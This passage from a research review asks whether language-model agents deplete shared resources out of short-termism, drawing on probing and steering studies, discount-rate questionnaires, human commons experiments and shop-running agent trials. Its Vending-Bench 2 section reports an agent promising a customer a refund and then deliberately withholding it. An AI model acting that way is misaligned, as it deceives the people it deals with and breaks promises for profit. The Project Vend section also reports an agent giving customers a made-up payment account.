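A probe can combine pieces of information that the model itself never combines. The grid prompt already contains the map, the position and the goal, and the researchers could read almost the whole map from the hidden state. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was trained on correct answers for 1,200 maps, whereas the model had only its instructions.

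Information can become harder to read from a model's internals even as its behaviour improves. In Okcu and colleagues' maze with a key and a locked door, a probe could identify the model's exact position in 34.8% of unseen states before the model reasoned, but only 13.1% afterwards. Yet the model's actions fitted its apparent beliefs and preferences better after reasoning. The estimated value it lost by not choosing the best action, given those beliefs, fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

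Shifting the model's hidden state in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random shift of the same size. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct changed its preferred action in at least 90% of cases, except when the model was already at least 95% certain, where the rate was 62.5%. Being able to read information from a model therefore doesn't guarantee being able to control the model with it, although other edits might have worked and the hidden information may still influence decisions.

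#### What steering adds

Luo and colleagues likewise found that pushing the hidden state in the probe's direction had little consistent effect. They then measured how the hidden state normally changes when the values of the available actions change, for example when the same cell is blocked in one prompt and free in another. Adding that kind of change in the later layers shifted the model's preferences more reliably towards the better action.

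For a full test, the probe chose which action to favour and the edit pushed the model towards it.

| Model | Grid success, before → after | Average shopping reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

All six results improved. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that hidden-state changes linked to differences in value can affect the model's actions. It doesn't show that the model had worked out the better action and ignored it. The trained probe decided which action to favour, so some of the improvement came from what the probe had learned. In the grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, which could raise success without any steering. The tests used only 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B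 was six maps.

The prompts asked for an action without an explanation, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at low reasoning effort. The gap therefore partly reflects quick decisions, and Okcu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning first would reduce it. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and GPT-OSS-20B from 2025, and both are far weaker than current leading models. Outside researchers can't run the same test on closed models because it requires access to hidden states. The evidence from newer models is behavioural. For example, Bansal and colleagues found that agents in SMB Bench wrote down correct diagnoses but seldom acted on them.

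Deb and Krishnan also object that evidence from probes and single decisions doesn't show how much the unused knowledge would have helped. The steering results give a rough idea for the grid. The probe ranked the best move first in at least about 98% of states, but the steered models still failed on 32% to 70% of the maps.

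## Questionnaires on sooner and later rewards

In the simulations, an agent's moves depend on how much it values later outcomes, but also on its forecasts and often on what it expects other agents to do. Questionnaires on time preference remove most of these complications. The model chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, with both amounts and dates stated.

### From a choice to a discount rate

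Suppose a person can have $50 today or a larger sum in 100 days. They turn down the later sum if it is $100, accept it if it is $130, and find the two options equally good if it is $115. To this person, $115 in 100 days is worth $50 today.

Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula V = A/(1 + kD). A is the later sum, D is the delay in days, V is what the later sum is worth today, and k is the discount rate. A higher k means less patience. For the person above, k is (115/50 − 1)/100, or 0.013.

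Kirby, Petry and Bickel's Monetary Choice Questionnaire asks 27 questions of this kind, and a person's k is the value that fits most of their answers. In the 1999 study, people who did not use drugs also averaged 0.013, and heroin patients averaged 0.025. At 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth 100/2.3 today, or about $43. Several language models score 0.0016 on the same questionnaire, which makes the $100 worth 100/1.16, or about $86.

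The formula describes hyperbolic discounting. Exponential discounting, used in the lake example, multiplies the value by the same factor for every day of delay. The table shows what a delayed $100 is worth today under each. The exponential curve has a daily factor of about 0.992 so that it matches the first hyperbolic curve at 100 days.

| Delay | Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 | Exponential | Hyperbolic, k = 0.0016 |
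|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $72 | $78 | $95 |
| 100 days | $43 | $43 | $86 |
| 200 days | $28 | $19 | $76 |
| 365 days | $17 | $5 | $63 |

A hyperbolic curve probably describes people better, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). It also allows a person's preference to reverse as the payments get closer. At k = 0.013, a person prefers $50 today to $100 in 100 days, because the $100 is worth only $43 to them now. If both payments move 100 days further away, the $50 is worth $22 and the $100 is worth $28, so the person plans to wait for the $100. After 100 days, the $50 is available immediately, and they take it. An agent that discounted like this could sincerely plan to hold back next month and then fail to do so, which an observer could mistake for a gap between diagnosis and action.

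### From GPT-3.5 to smoother curves

Early chat models were impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices such as 1,000 tokens of an imaginary currency in one month or 2,000 tokens a year after that. The later rewards implied interest rates of between 5% and 200% a year. GPT-3.5's chance of waiting depended on the length of the delay but not on the size of the later reward. No discount rate fits these choices, because a discount rate describes how much extra money makes up for a delay. GPT-3.5 did respond to the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time, so it could tell which was larger.

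GPT-4 took the interest rate into account but was still less patient than people in earlier studies. Asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe future events without a special tense. Earlier research had found that speakers of such languages save and plan more. The offers were the same in all 22 languages, so the models' measured patience depended on the language used. It probably reflected patterns in their training text.

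Later models gave more orderly answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and larger sums after delays of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model scale. The shape of the curve alone doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on future value, because hyperbolic curves can describe very different levels of patience, as the two hyperbolic columns in the table above show. The analysis excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so its results don't describe language models in general.

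*EconEvals* (2025) had models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger amount later. With a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted a lower interest rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered more consistently. In a separate test, the prompt stated the interest rate to apply. This is a useful control because wrong answers indicate trouble with the calculation, whatever the model's preferences.

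### Answers that depend on the prompt

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a prompt can change a model's time preference. The researchers told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them lists of choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first question at which it would choose the later payment. From that answer the researchers calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so an instruction could change it by at most 0.33.

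Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. They also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. Grok-3 and a Gemma model gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the prompt. GPT-4o discounted later rewards more when told to be future-oriented.

The answer format and the tiny stakes of 20 cents may have contributed to GPT-4o's result. A patient respondent switches early in the list and so has to give a low number, which is easy to get backwards when the prompt allows only a number. Still, GPT-4o's answers were scattered here but formed a smooth curve for $1,000, so a regular pattern in one questionnaire doesn't guarantee one in another.

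For the two models that did respond, a single sentence moved the measured preference across most of the available range. This is desirable because an assistant should be able to plan for users with different priorities. But it means the rate measured without such a sentence is a default that the wording of a task can easily override.

Reasoning models are not always consistent either. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used later rewards of about $25, $55 and $85 and varied the earlier reward and the delay. A model with any ordinary discount curve should become more willing to wait as the extra reward for waiting grows or the delay shrinks. Most models, including several reasoning variants, showed no such regular pattern. A discount rate calculated from such irregular answers doesn't predict the model's next choice. Choices about risk are similarly unreliable. *The Innate Economic Preferences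 of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that twelve models' preferences shifted with how the options were presented.

### Patient on the standard form

The most detailed study of time preference in language models is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026). They first gave models the 27-question form. They also told two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer as either a 35-year-old with a stable job or a heroin user in treatment.

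The researchers then looked for switch points in the two small models, the amounts at which the answer changed from "now" to "later". They kept the immediate sum and the delay the same and tried later sums of up to 20 times the immediate one. Each switch point gives a separate estimate of k.

| Respondent | k on the standard form | Questions with a switch point | Median k from switch points |
|---|---|---|---|
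| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B as heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B as heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | – | – |
| Claude | 0.0016 | – | – |
| Human controls | 0.013 | – | – |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | – | – |

On the standard form, the models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of the human controls. The low end comes from Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user. Without that role, the range is about five to eight. These models are patient only compared with people. At k = 0.0016, a model treats $100 now as equal to $158 in a year. *The Paradox of Doom* gives about 5% a year as a typical discount rate in macroeconomic models, and at that rate $100 now equals $105 in a year.

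The switch points give a very different result. By this measure, both small models in the ordinary role were less patient than the human controls, and Qwen3-8B usually had no switch point at all. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switch point as extreme impatience. This can't fully explain Qwen3-8B's missing switch points, because it must have chosen "later" on many of the original questions to score 0.0016. In some cases, it may have chosen "later" at every amount. When playing a heroin user and reasoning aloud, it once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately, and described this as good for impulse control.

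Written reasoning often made Qwen3-4B's choices worse. The model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing the value of having cash at once. On another question, it gave almost identical reasons for preferring the money now when the later sum was $924 and when it was $925, but answered "now" in the first case and "later" in the second. It also argued for taking $14 today and then answered "later". These contradictions resemble the way models in planning tasks fail to act on their own diagnoses, but Qwen3-4B's reasons were often so poor that following them would not have helped.

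### Payments that arrive after the deadline

A separate test asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a time horizon. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the right choice however patient the model is.

The table shows how often six of the models answered correctly. It also shows how often they chose the larger sum when the prompt set no horizon, for each order of the options.

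| Model | Right answer, horizon of 1–5 years | Chose larger sum, no horizon, listed second | Chose larger sum, no horizon, listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | at least 95% | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 99% | 92% | 83% |

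Several frontier models scored between 95% and 100%, including the three Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored exactly 50% because it almost always picked the first option when the horizon was one to five years. Qwen3-4B mistakenly chose the ten-year payment more often as the horizon grew, reaching 92% at five years, as though a longer horizon meant it should think long-term.

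This error is the reverse of short-termism, because the model gives up a payment it could have had for one that comes too late. It is still a failure of foresight, because the model does not work out what will have happened by the deadline. An agent with this fault could also misuse a simulation's end date, even if the prompt states it clearly.

The Claude models choose the $20,000 at every horizon below ten years and the larger sum from ten years on. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue from this that the models pass by using a simple cutoff, but with these two payment dates, correct reasoning produces the same cutoff. Better evidence for their view is that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years, which are long enough for both payments to arrive. Opus 4.7 did not, so its results are just as consistent with careful reasoning.

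When no horizon was given, Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever option came second, so its 62% average for choosing the larger sum isn't evidence of moderate patience. GPT-5.4 responded more sensibly to the amounts. It waited for $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for $300,000 in all of them. Waiting for the $100,000 makes sense at any discount rate below about 18% a year.

### Locating and steering time preference

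Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, to find where a model makes such choices. In one experiment, they ran it on the same prompt with and without an eight-month horizon. They copied the activity of one component at a time from one run into the other to see which copies changed the choice. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. The attention component of layer 24, which brings in information from earlier in the text, had an especially large effect.

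By the end of the prompt, the hidden states were ordered by the stated horizon, from seconds to centuries, but did not yet separate the two choices. The choices became clearly distinct over the next few tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply. The model therefore had usable information about the horizon, even though its choices often didn't reflect it. Still, layers 17 to 35 make up more than half of the model and aren't specific to time. Many of the same layers also showed, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic already contained errors.

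They next tried to steer the model by adding the average difference between its hidden states for long-term and short-term answers. At the highest usable strength, steering in layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, but a probe read the difference most accurately in layer 26, a mismatch also found with the probes of action value. Steering also changed the model's open-ended advice, which focused more on resilience when steered in one direction and more on deadlines when steered in the other. The researchers tested this on only 13 prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the results. They did not report whether steering helped the model respect a deadline.

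*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) provides stronger evidence that steering can change time preference. Shenk also worked on the other study, and both used Qwen3 models, so the two are not fully independent. Mráz and Shenk calculated a similar direction for the larger Qwen3-32B from answers about short-term and long-term plans, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days or where it wants to be in ten years. They then tested the direction on questions about money, which they had not used to calculate it.

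| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate sum |
|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 |
| None | 2.67 |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 |

These are averages over delays from one hour to ten years. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects and did not consistently push the model one way. The direction probably captures more than time, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic. But a change in style alone would not obviously make a model accept 12% extra instead of 167%.

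Mráz and Shenk also tried steering on a travel-planning test. A moderate push towards the long term helped the model pass more commonsense checks, but the strongest push made it worse. The model almost never produced a fully correct itinerary, with or without steering. Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with simply telling the model to think long-term, so it's unclear whether editing the hidden state has any practical advantage.

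### Patient answers and depleted resources

If models valued fish as they value dollars on the standard form, they should easily preserve the GovSim lake. Suppose the other four users take 10 fish each, and the fifth can take either 60 now or 10 a month for a year. At k = 0.0016, the year's catch is worth about 97 fish today, so the user chooses the monthly catch. At the human controls' rate of 0.013, it is worth only about 49, so the user takes the 60.

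The energy-reserve runs differ even more from the questionnaires. Their results resembled those of selfish users with daily discount factors of about 0.90 to 0.92. Someone who applied a daily factor of 0.92 to money would value $100 received in 100 days at about two cents today.

Few models took both kinds of test, so part of the contrast could come from differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 took both. GPT-4o's choices about $1,000 followed a smooth curve, which *Utility Engineering* treats as a sign that the model gives the future considerable weight, but groups of GPT-4o agents lost the GovSim pasture in four of five runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always respected the deadline, but its groups lost Rehm's lake after an average of 2.6 rounds when they had no binding laws.

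One explanation is that models have learned the expected answers. Their training data contain plenty of financial advice and accounts of experiments in which children can have one marshmallow now or two if they wait. The results for the small Qwen models fit this explanation well, since they gave patient answers to the published questions and erratic ones when the amounts changed. The explanation is less clearly right for Claude and Gemini, because the researchers looked for switch points only in the Qwen models.

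Money also differs from most of the things agents manage. A person who can borrow at 5% should accept any safe offer that pays more than that, even if they are very impatient, because they can borrow to spend today and repay the loan later. A model may apply the same reasoning, in which case its answers are weak evidence of how it weighs delay in other settings. The questions also state exactly what waiting will bring, whereas in a fishery the agent has to work that out from the growth rule and guess what the others will take. An agent that gives weight to later months could therefore answer patiently and still help empty the lake, because it forecasts badly or expects the others to overfish.

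Repetition also makes occasional mistakes matter more. A model that makes the patient choice 90% of the time looks patient on a questionnaire, but five such agents, each choosing once a month, make 60 choices in a year. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are patient is about 0.2%. One impatient choice won't necessarily ruin a lake, but several in the same month can. Such mistakes could contribute to slow declines, but they don't explain why so many GovSim groups took everything in the first month.

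The choice may also depend on who benefits. In *EconEvals* and in Mráz and Shenk's study, the money goes to a user, so the model may be giving prudent advice rather than expressing its own preference. In the lake experiment, an agent's restraint mostly helps four others. None of these studies compared the same choice made for oneself and for others. Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini were future-oriented when told to act as an AI, but that instruction changed the model's role, not who received the money.

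The questionnaires are only weak evidence against steep discounting as the usual cause of depletion, because the answers change easily with the amounts, the wording and the order of the options. The discount rates all concern money or an imaginary currency, so they don't show how models weigh delayed illness, environmental damage or deaths.

A more direct test would ask an agent, during a run, to choose between $60 now and $10 a month for a year, and then let it fish in a lake with the same payoffs and partners who always take 10. If it chose the monthly payments and then took 60 fish, low weight on later outcomes would be an unlikely explanation for its catch. As a second check, researchers could steer the agent towards the long term. If this changed its answers about money but not its catch, they would have good reason to look for the fault in its forecasts, expectations or follow-through.

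## Human comparison groups and deployed agents

People in laboratory experiments also overuse resources, far more often when they share them with others than when they manage them alone. Some of the failures in the simulations may therefore come from the difficulty of sharing a resource, which affects people as well as language models.

### What people do with a shared resource

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarises experiments that Ostrom published with Roy Gardner and James Walker in 1994. In each round, every player had 10 or 25 tokens to divide between a shared resource and a safe alternative that paid 5 cents a token. The more the group put into the resource, the less each token earned there. The table shows groups' earnings as a percentage of the maximum.

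| Condition | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Players can fine one another, no discussion | – | 39% |
| One discussion, then fines | – | 85% |
| Groups that agreed their own limits and fines | – | 93% |

The overuse in these groups was not short-termist, because the resource was reset each round and overuse did no harm in later rounds. Many players followed rules of thumb, such as investing more whenever the last round's return was above 5 cents. In a 1997 study that Ostrom describes, Peter Deadman gave simple software agents similar rules, and they did about as badly as the people.

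Discussion helped a great deal, even though the agreements were not binding. Players broke them in only 5% of decisions with 10 tokens and 13% with 25 tokens. They also scolded the anonymous cheats, who tended to return to the agreed level afterwards. GovSim's agents gained much less from talking and hardly ever scolded one another.

Fines without discussion achieved little, because the cost of imposing and paying them cancelled the gain. The 93% in the last row probably makes the result look better than it is, since it covers only the four of the six groups that chose to adopt rules. The other two earned 56%.

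In *Continuous versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments*, Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues (2022) used a resource whose level carries over from one period to the next, as in an aquifer. After ten minutes of practice, students drew on it for ten minutes, either alone or in pairs that could not talk. The level started at 15 and gained a fixed 0.56 units per period. Extraction became cheaper as the level rose and was free at 20.

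Once the level settles, a pair can take only the 0.56 units that flow in, whether the level is high or low. But with an equal share, each player earns about 0.63 per period at a level of 20 and only about 0.25 at 6.58, because extraction costs more when the level is lower. A cooperating pair would end at 20. Two selfish players who plan far ahead would end at 6.58, and two who consider only the current payoff would end close to zero.

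| | Alone | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 people | 95 pairs |
| Ended with a level below 10 | 3% | 51% |
| Classified as myopic | 2.5% | 18% |
| Share of the best possible earnings | 88% | 48% to 64% |

"Myopic" here means that extraction followed the path of someone who considers only the current payoff. The people in pairs were different students from the same university, and there is no reason to think they were seven times as likely to be impatient, so sharing the resource apparently made more of them extract myopically.

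Pairs were also less likely to be myopic when the players could respond to each other quickly. When players could change their extraction only every ten seconds, 14 of 46 pairs counted as myopic, compared with 3 of 49 when they could change it every second. Djiguemde and colleagues suggest that a player who can react quickly can try restraint without losing much, see whether the other follows, and retaliate if not. People who played alone did about equally well at either speed, so the slower version was not simply harder to understand. Most commons simulations with language models resemble the slower version, since the agents choose once a round without seeing the others' choices.

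Another 19 pairs kept the level near 15 throughout. They protected the resource without finding the best plan, much as GPT-4o's overcautious groups did in the GovSim fishery.

Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, also found that people struggled to cooperate even when they had a lot to gain. The most common behaviour fitted strategies that respond only to the current stock, as in Levhari and Mirman's model. Pairs in *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* settled at different stock levels. Simple rules of thumb led to levels close to those of the best equilibrium, so people can look after a resource fairly well without calculating much.

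In a 2010 experiment by Marco Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues, five players collected tokens from a shared computer grid that started with 210. According to Reason magazine, talking made a big difference. Djiguemde and colleagues add that punishment helped only when combined with communication.

### People and models in the same game

Few studies have put people and language models in the same commons. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) did, using an orchard of six trees and up to 64 apples. Apples grow back faster on trees that have more of them, and a tree dies when somebody picks its last apple. One extra player, a bot, picked apples constantly, and the researchers removed apples at random up to three times per run.

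Groups of GPT-4 agents usually stripped the orchard before step 250. People did well enough that the researchers gave them a harder version, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, and on average people still had about 60% of the trees and 25% of the apples. The models did not play the harder version because they had already failed the easier one.

In the shorter game, people and models obtained apples at similar rates. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people left the last apple on a tree and the models took it. The models may have failed to plan ahead, or they may have been unable to tell which apple was the last. People saw the orchard on a screen, while GPT-4 read a written summary of a text map. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

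Communication helped the models more than the people, who were already doing well. The models still didn't reach the human level. Both groups mostly exchanged observations and rarely proposed plans or agreements. Ostrom's players, by contrast, used their meetings to agree on how much each person would invest.

Borah compared models with 19 human groups in the first round of a game in which one privileged player moves last. The sustainable amount is $15.

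| Privileged player | Average amount taken |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $17.40 |
| People | $18.16 |
| GPT-5 | $25.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $72.60 |

GPT-4o was slightly more restrained than people, GPT-5 took about 40% more than people, and GPT-4o-mini took four times as much. The models differed from one another more than GPT-4o differed from people, so treating models as a single group to compare with people is too simple.

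Looking only at the first round can also make models seem more human than they are. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested open models on a ten-round public goods game and compared them with published human data. Eight of 11 models started with contributions close to those of people, but none finished close to them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most such superficial changes had no clear effect, but cooperation that depends this much on the order of the options can't reflect a stable attitude to the future or to other players.

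People and models can also react to the same information in opposite ways. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports this result for GPT agents and people who chose between roads after receiving the same tip and warning. If every copy of a model avoids the quiet road because it expects a rush there, the copies will crowd the other one. This would resemble the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, where agents crowded one server and left the other nearly idle.

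### An agent in charge of a real shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Its job was to make a profit, but the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

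Discounts are the best example of a problem that the agent recognised and then failed to fix. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. This failure is probably not short-termism, because an unnecessary discount loses money immediately as well as later. Anthropic thought the model was too willing to agree to requests because it had been trained as a helpful assistant.

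The largest single loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after an employee asked for one made of tungsten. Claudius bought a batch and sold them for less than it had paid. Its mistake was quoting prices without checking costs. Claudius also made a factual error when it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, whereas a seller that cared too much about immediate profit would have taken the money.

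Claudius's promises to customers are closer to short-termism. It tended to answer requests at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, which pleased the customer but left the shop with a commitment it might not be able to meet. In the second phase, Anthropic made it research prices and delivery times before answering. Anthropic also used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking costs and customers, and the shop began to make money. Because these changes were made together, their separate effects are unclear. But requiring the research would not have helped much if the agent had already understood the later consequences and disregarded them.

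Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Both agents ran on similar models, so the manager probably shared the weakness it was supposed to correct.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated counterpart, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave models $500 and a vending machine to manage over many simulated days. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on an irrelevant problem. The failures were not clearly related to when the model's context filled up, so lost context was not the main explanation. Misreading a delivery date can leave the shelves empty a week later, but it is a factual mistake and is little evidence of how the agent values future results.

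Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 earned about $8,000 in it, a record at the time. It promised one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it, reasoning that every dollar counted. Withholding the refund was dishonest either way, but it was short-sighted only if cheating customers loses the business more money later in the simulation. If so, it fits the definition of short-termism better than anything in Project Vend.

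### Crawlers that overloaded small sites

Willis and colleagues mention a real-world case in which AI systems damaged a shared resource. Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, were competing to collect language-model training data from small code-hosting sites. They accidentally sent so many requests that some of the sites went down.

A site's capacity is a common-pool resource, because a server busy with one visitor's request has less time for everyone else's. But the case provides little evidence about how language models reason. These crawlers gathered text for language models, and a crawler can follow links without using one. Its operators usually decide how many requests it sends at once, whether it stays within a site's published limits, and whether it saves copies of pages to avoid fetching them again.

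The operators also had little reason to limit their requests. An extra request costs them almost nothing, while the site pays for the server. An operator could foresee the overload and still not slow down, especially if it expected competitors to use any capacity it left free. Unlike a fished-out lake, a site can usually recover once the traffic stops, so an operator loses little by overloading it for a day.

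An agent that sets its own rate of use would be a closer parallel to the experiments. Willis and colleagues imagine many assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone when demand is too high. Each assistant works for a different user, and they cannot negotiate. If a language model chose how often to call the service, researchers could check its logs for signs that it had predicted the slowdown.

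### Which way the experiments are likely to mislead

Most commons simulations have no institutions (rules that users can enforce on one another), so they probably make agents look worse than they would in practice. Rehm's groups did better when they could pass binding laws, and people in Ostrom's experiments did best with limits and fines they set themselves. Ostrom also reports that crude irrigation systems run by farmers in Nepal produced higher yields than modern concrete ones run by government agencies. A company that deploys agents on a shared budget can usually impose quotas. But a simulation without rules may be quite realistic for anonymous assistants that share an online service.

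Researchers also tend to save money by using small models or low reasoning effort, so their results probably overstate how often the best current models fail. More reasoning effort helped Gemini preserve the energy reserve, but it didn't help GPT or Grok. SMB Bench did test leading models, and most still did worse than a fixed buying rule. Businesses have the same reason to choose cheap models, so results from small models may apply fairly well to many real deployments.

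Telling agents the formula for how a resource renews probably makes them look better at managing it. The GovSim prompts state how fast the fish reproduce, whereas a real fishery manager has to estimate it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people took more of a shared resource when they were uncertain about it or differed from one another. Their own simulation includes neither condition, though it does leave out part of the renewal rule. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents depleted a shared environment more slowly when they received information about its current state. Agents that have to work with missing or outdated information will probably do worse than those in most experiments.

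Familiar games create a related problem, since a model may reproduce the usual result from its training data. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a bargaining game so that players should reject any offer below 40 points. Only the one model with reasoning training adjusted its threshold correctly. A model that shows restraint in a textbook commons game might also fail to adjust when the resource follows an unusual growth rule.

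The main problem with short runs is that they end before agents fail. The energy reserve usually ran out only after round 12, so a 12-round test would have missed most of these failures. Run length matters less in GovSim, where Curvo and colleagues found that groups typically collapsed when their first harvest took more than 70% of the fish. Short runs can also be unfair to agents, because an agent that empties the lake in its first month has no chance to learn from it. The students in Djiguemde and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had ten minutes of practice before their choices counted.

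Testing a model with copies of itself can bias its score in either direction. If one copy is too greedy, the others probably are too, so self-play makes the greed more destructive. Self-play also never exposes a cooperative model to less cooperative ones. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, one GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to ruin a group of GPT-4-turbo agents. Self-play scores are therefore probably too high for cooperative models that will interact with less cooperative ones, and too low for weak models whose partners could persuade them to hold back.

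Using few runs makes differences between models look more certain than they are, although it does not favour success or failure on average. With five runs per scenario, as in the original GovSim study, a model that fails 45% of the time would still succeed in all five about once in 20 attempts. A table covering many models and scenarios is therefore likely to include a few perfect scores from models that sometimes fail, and a few zeros from models that sometimes succeed.
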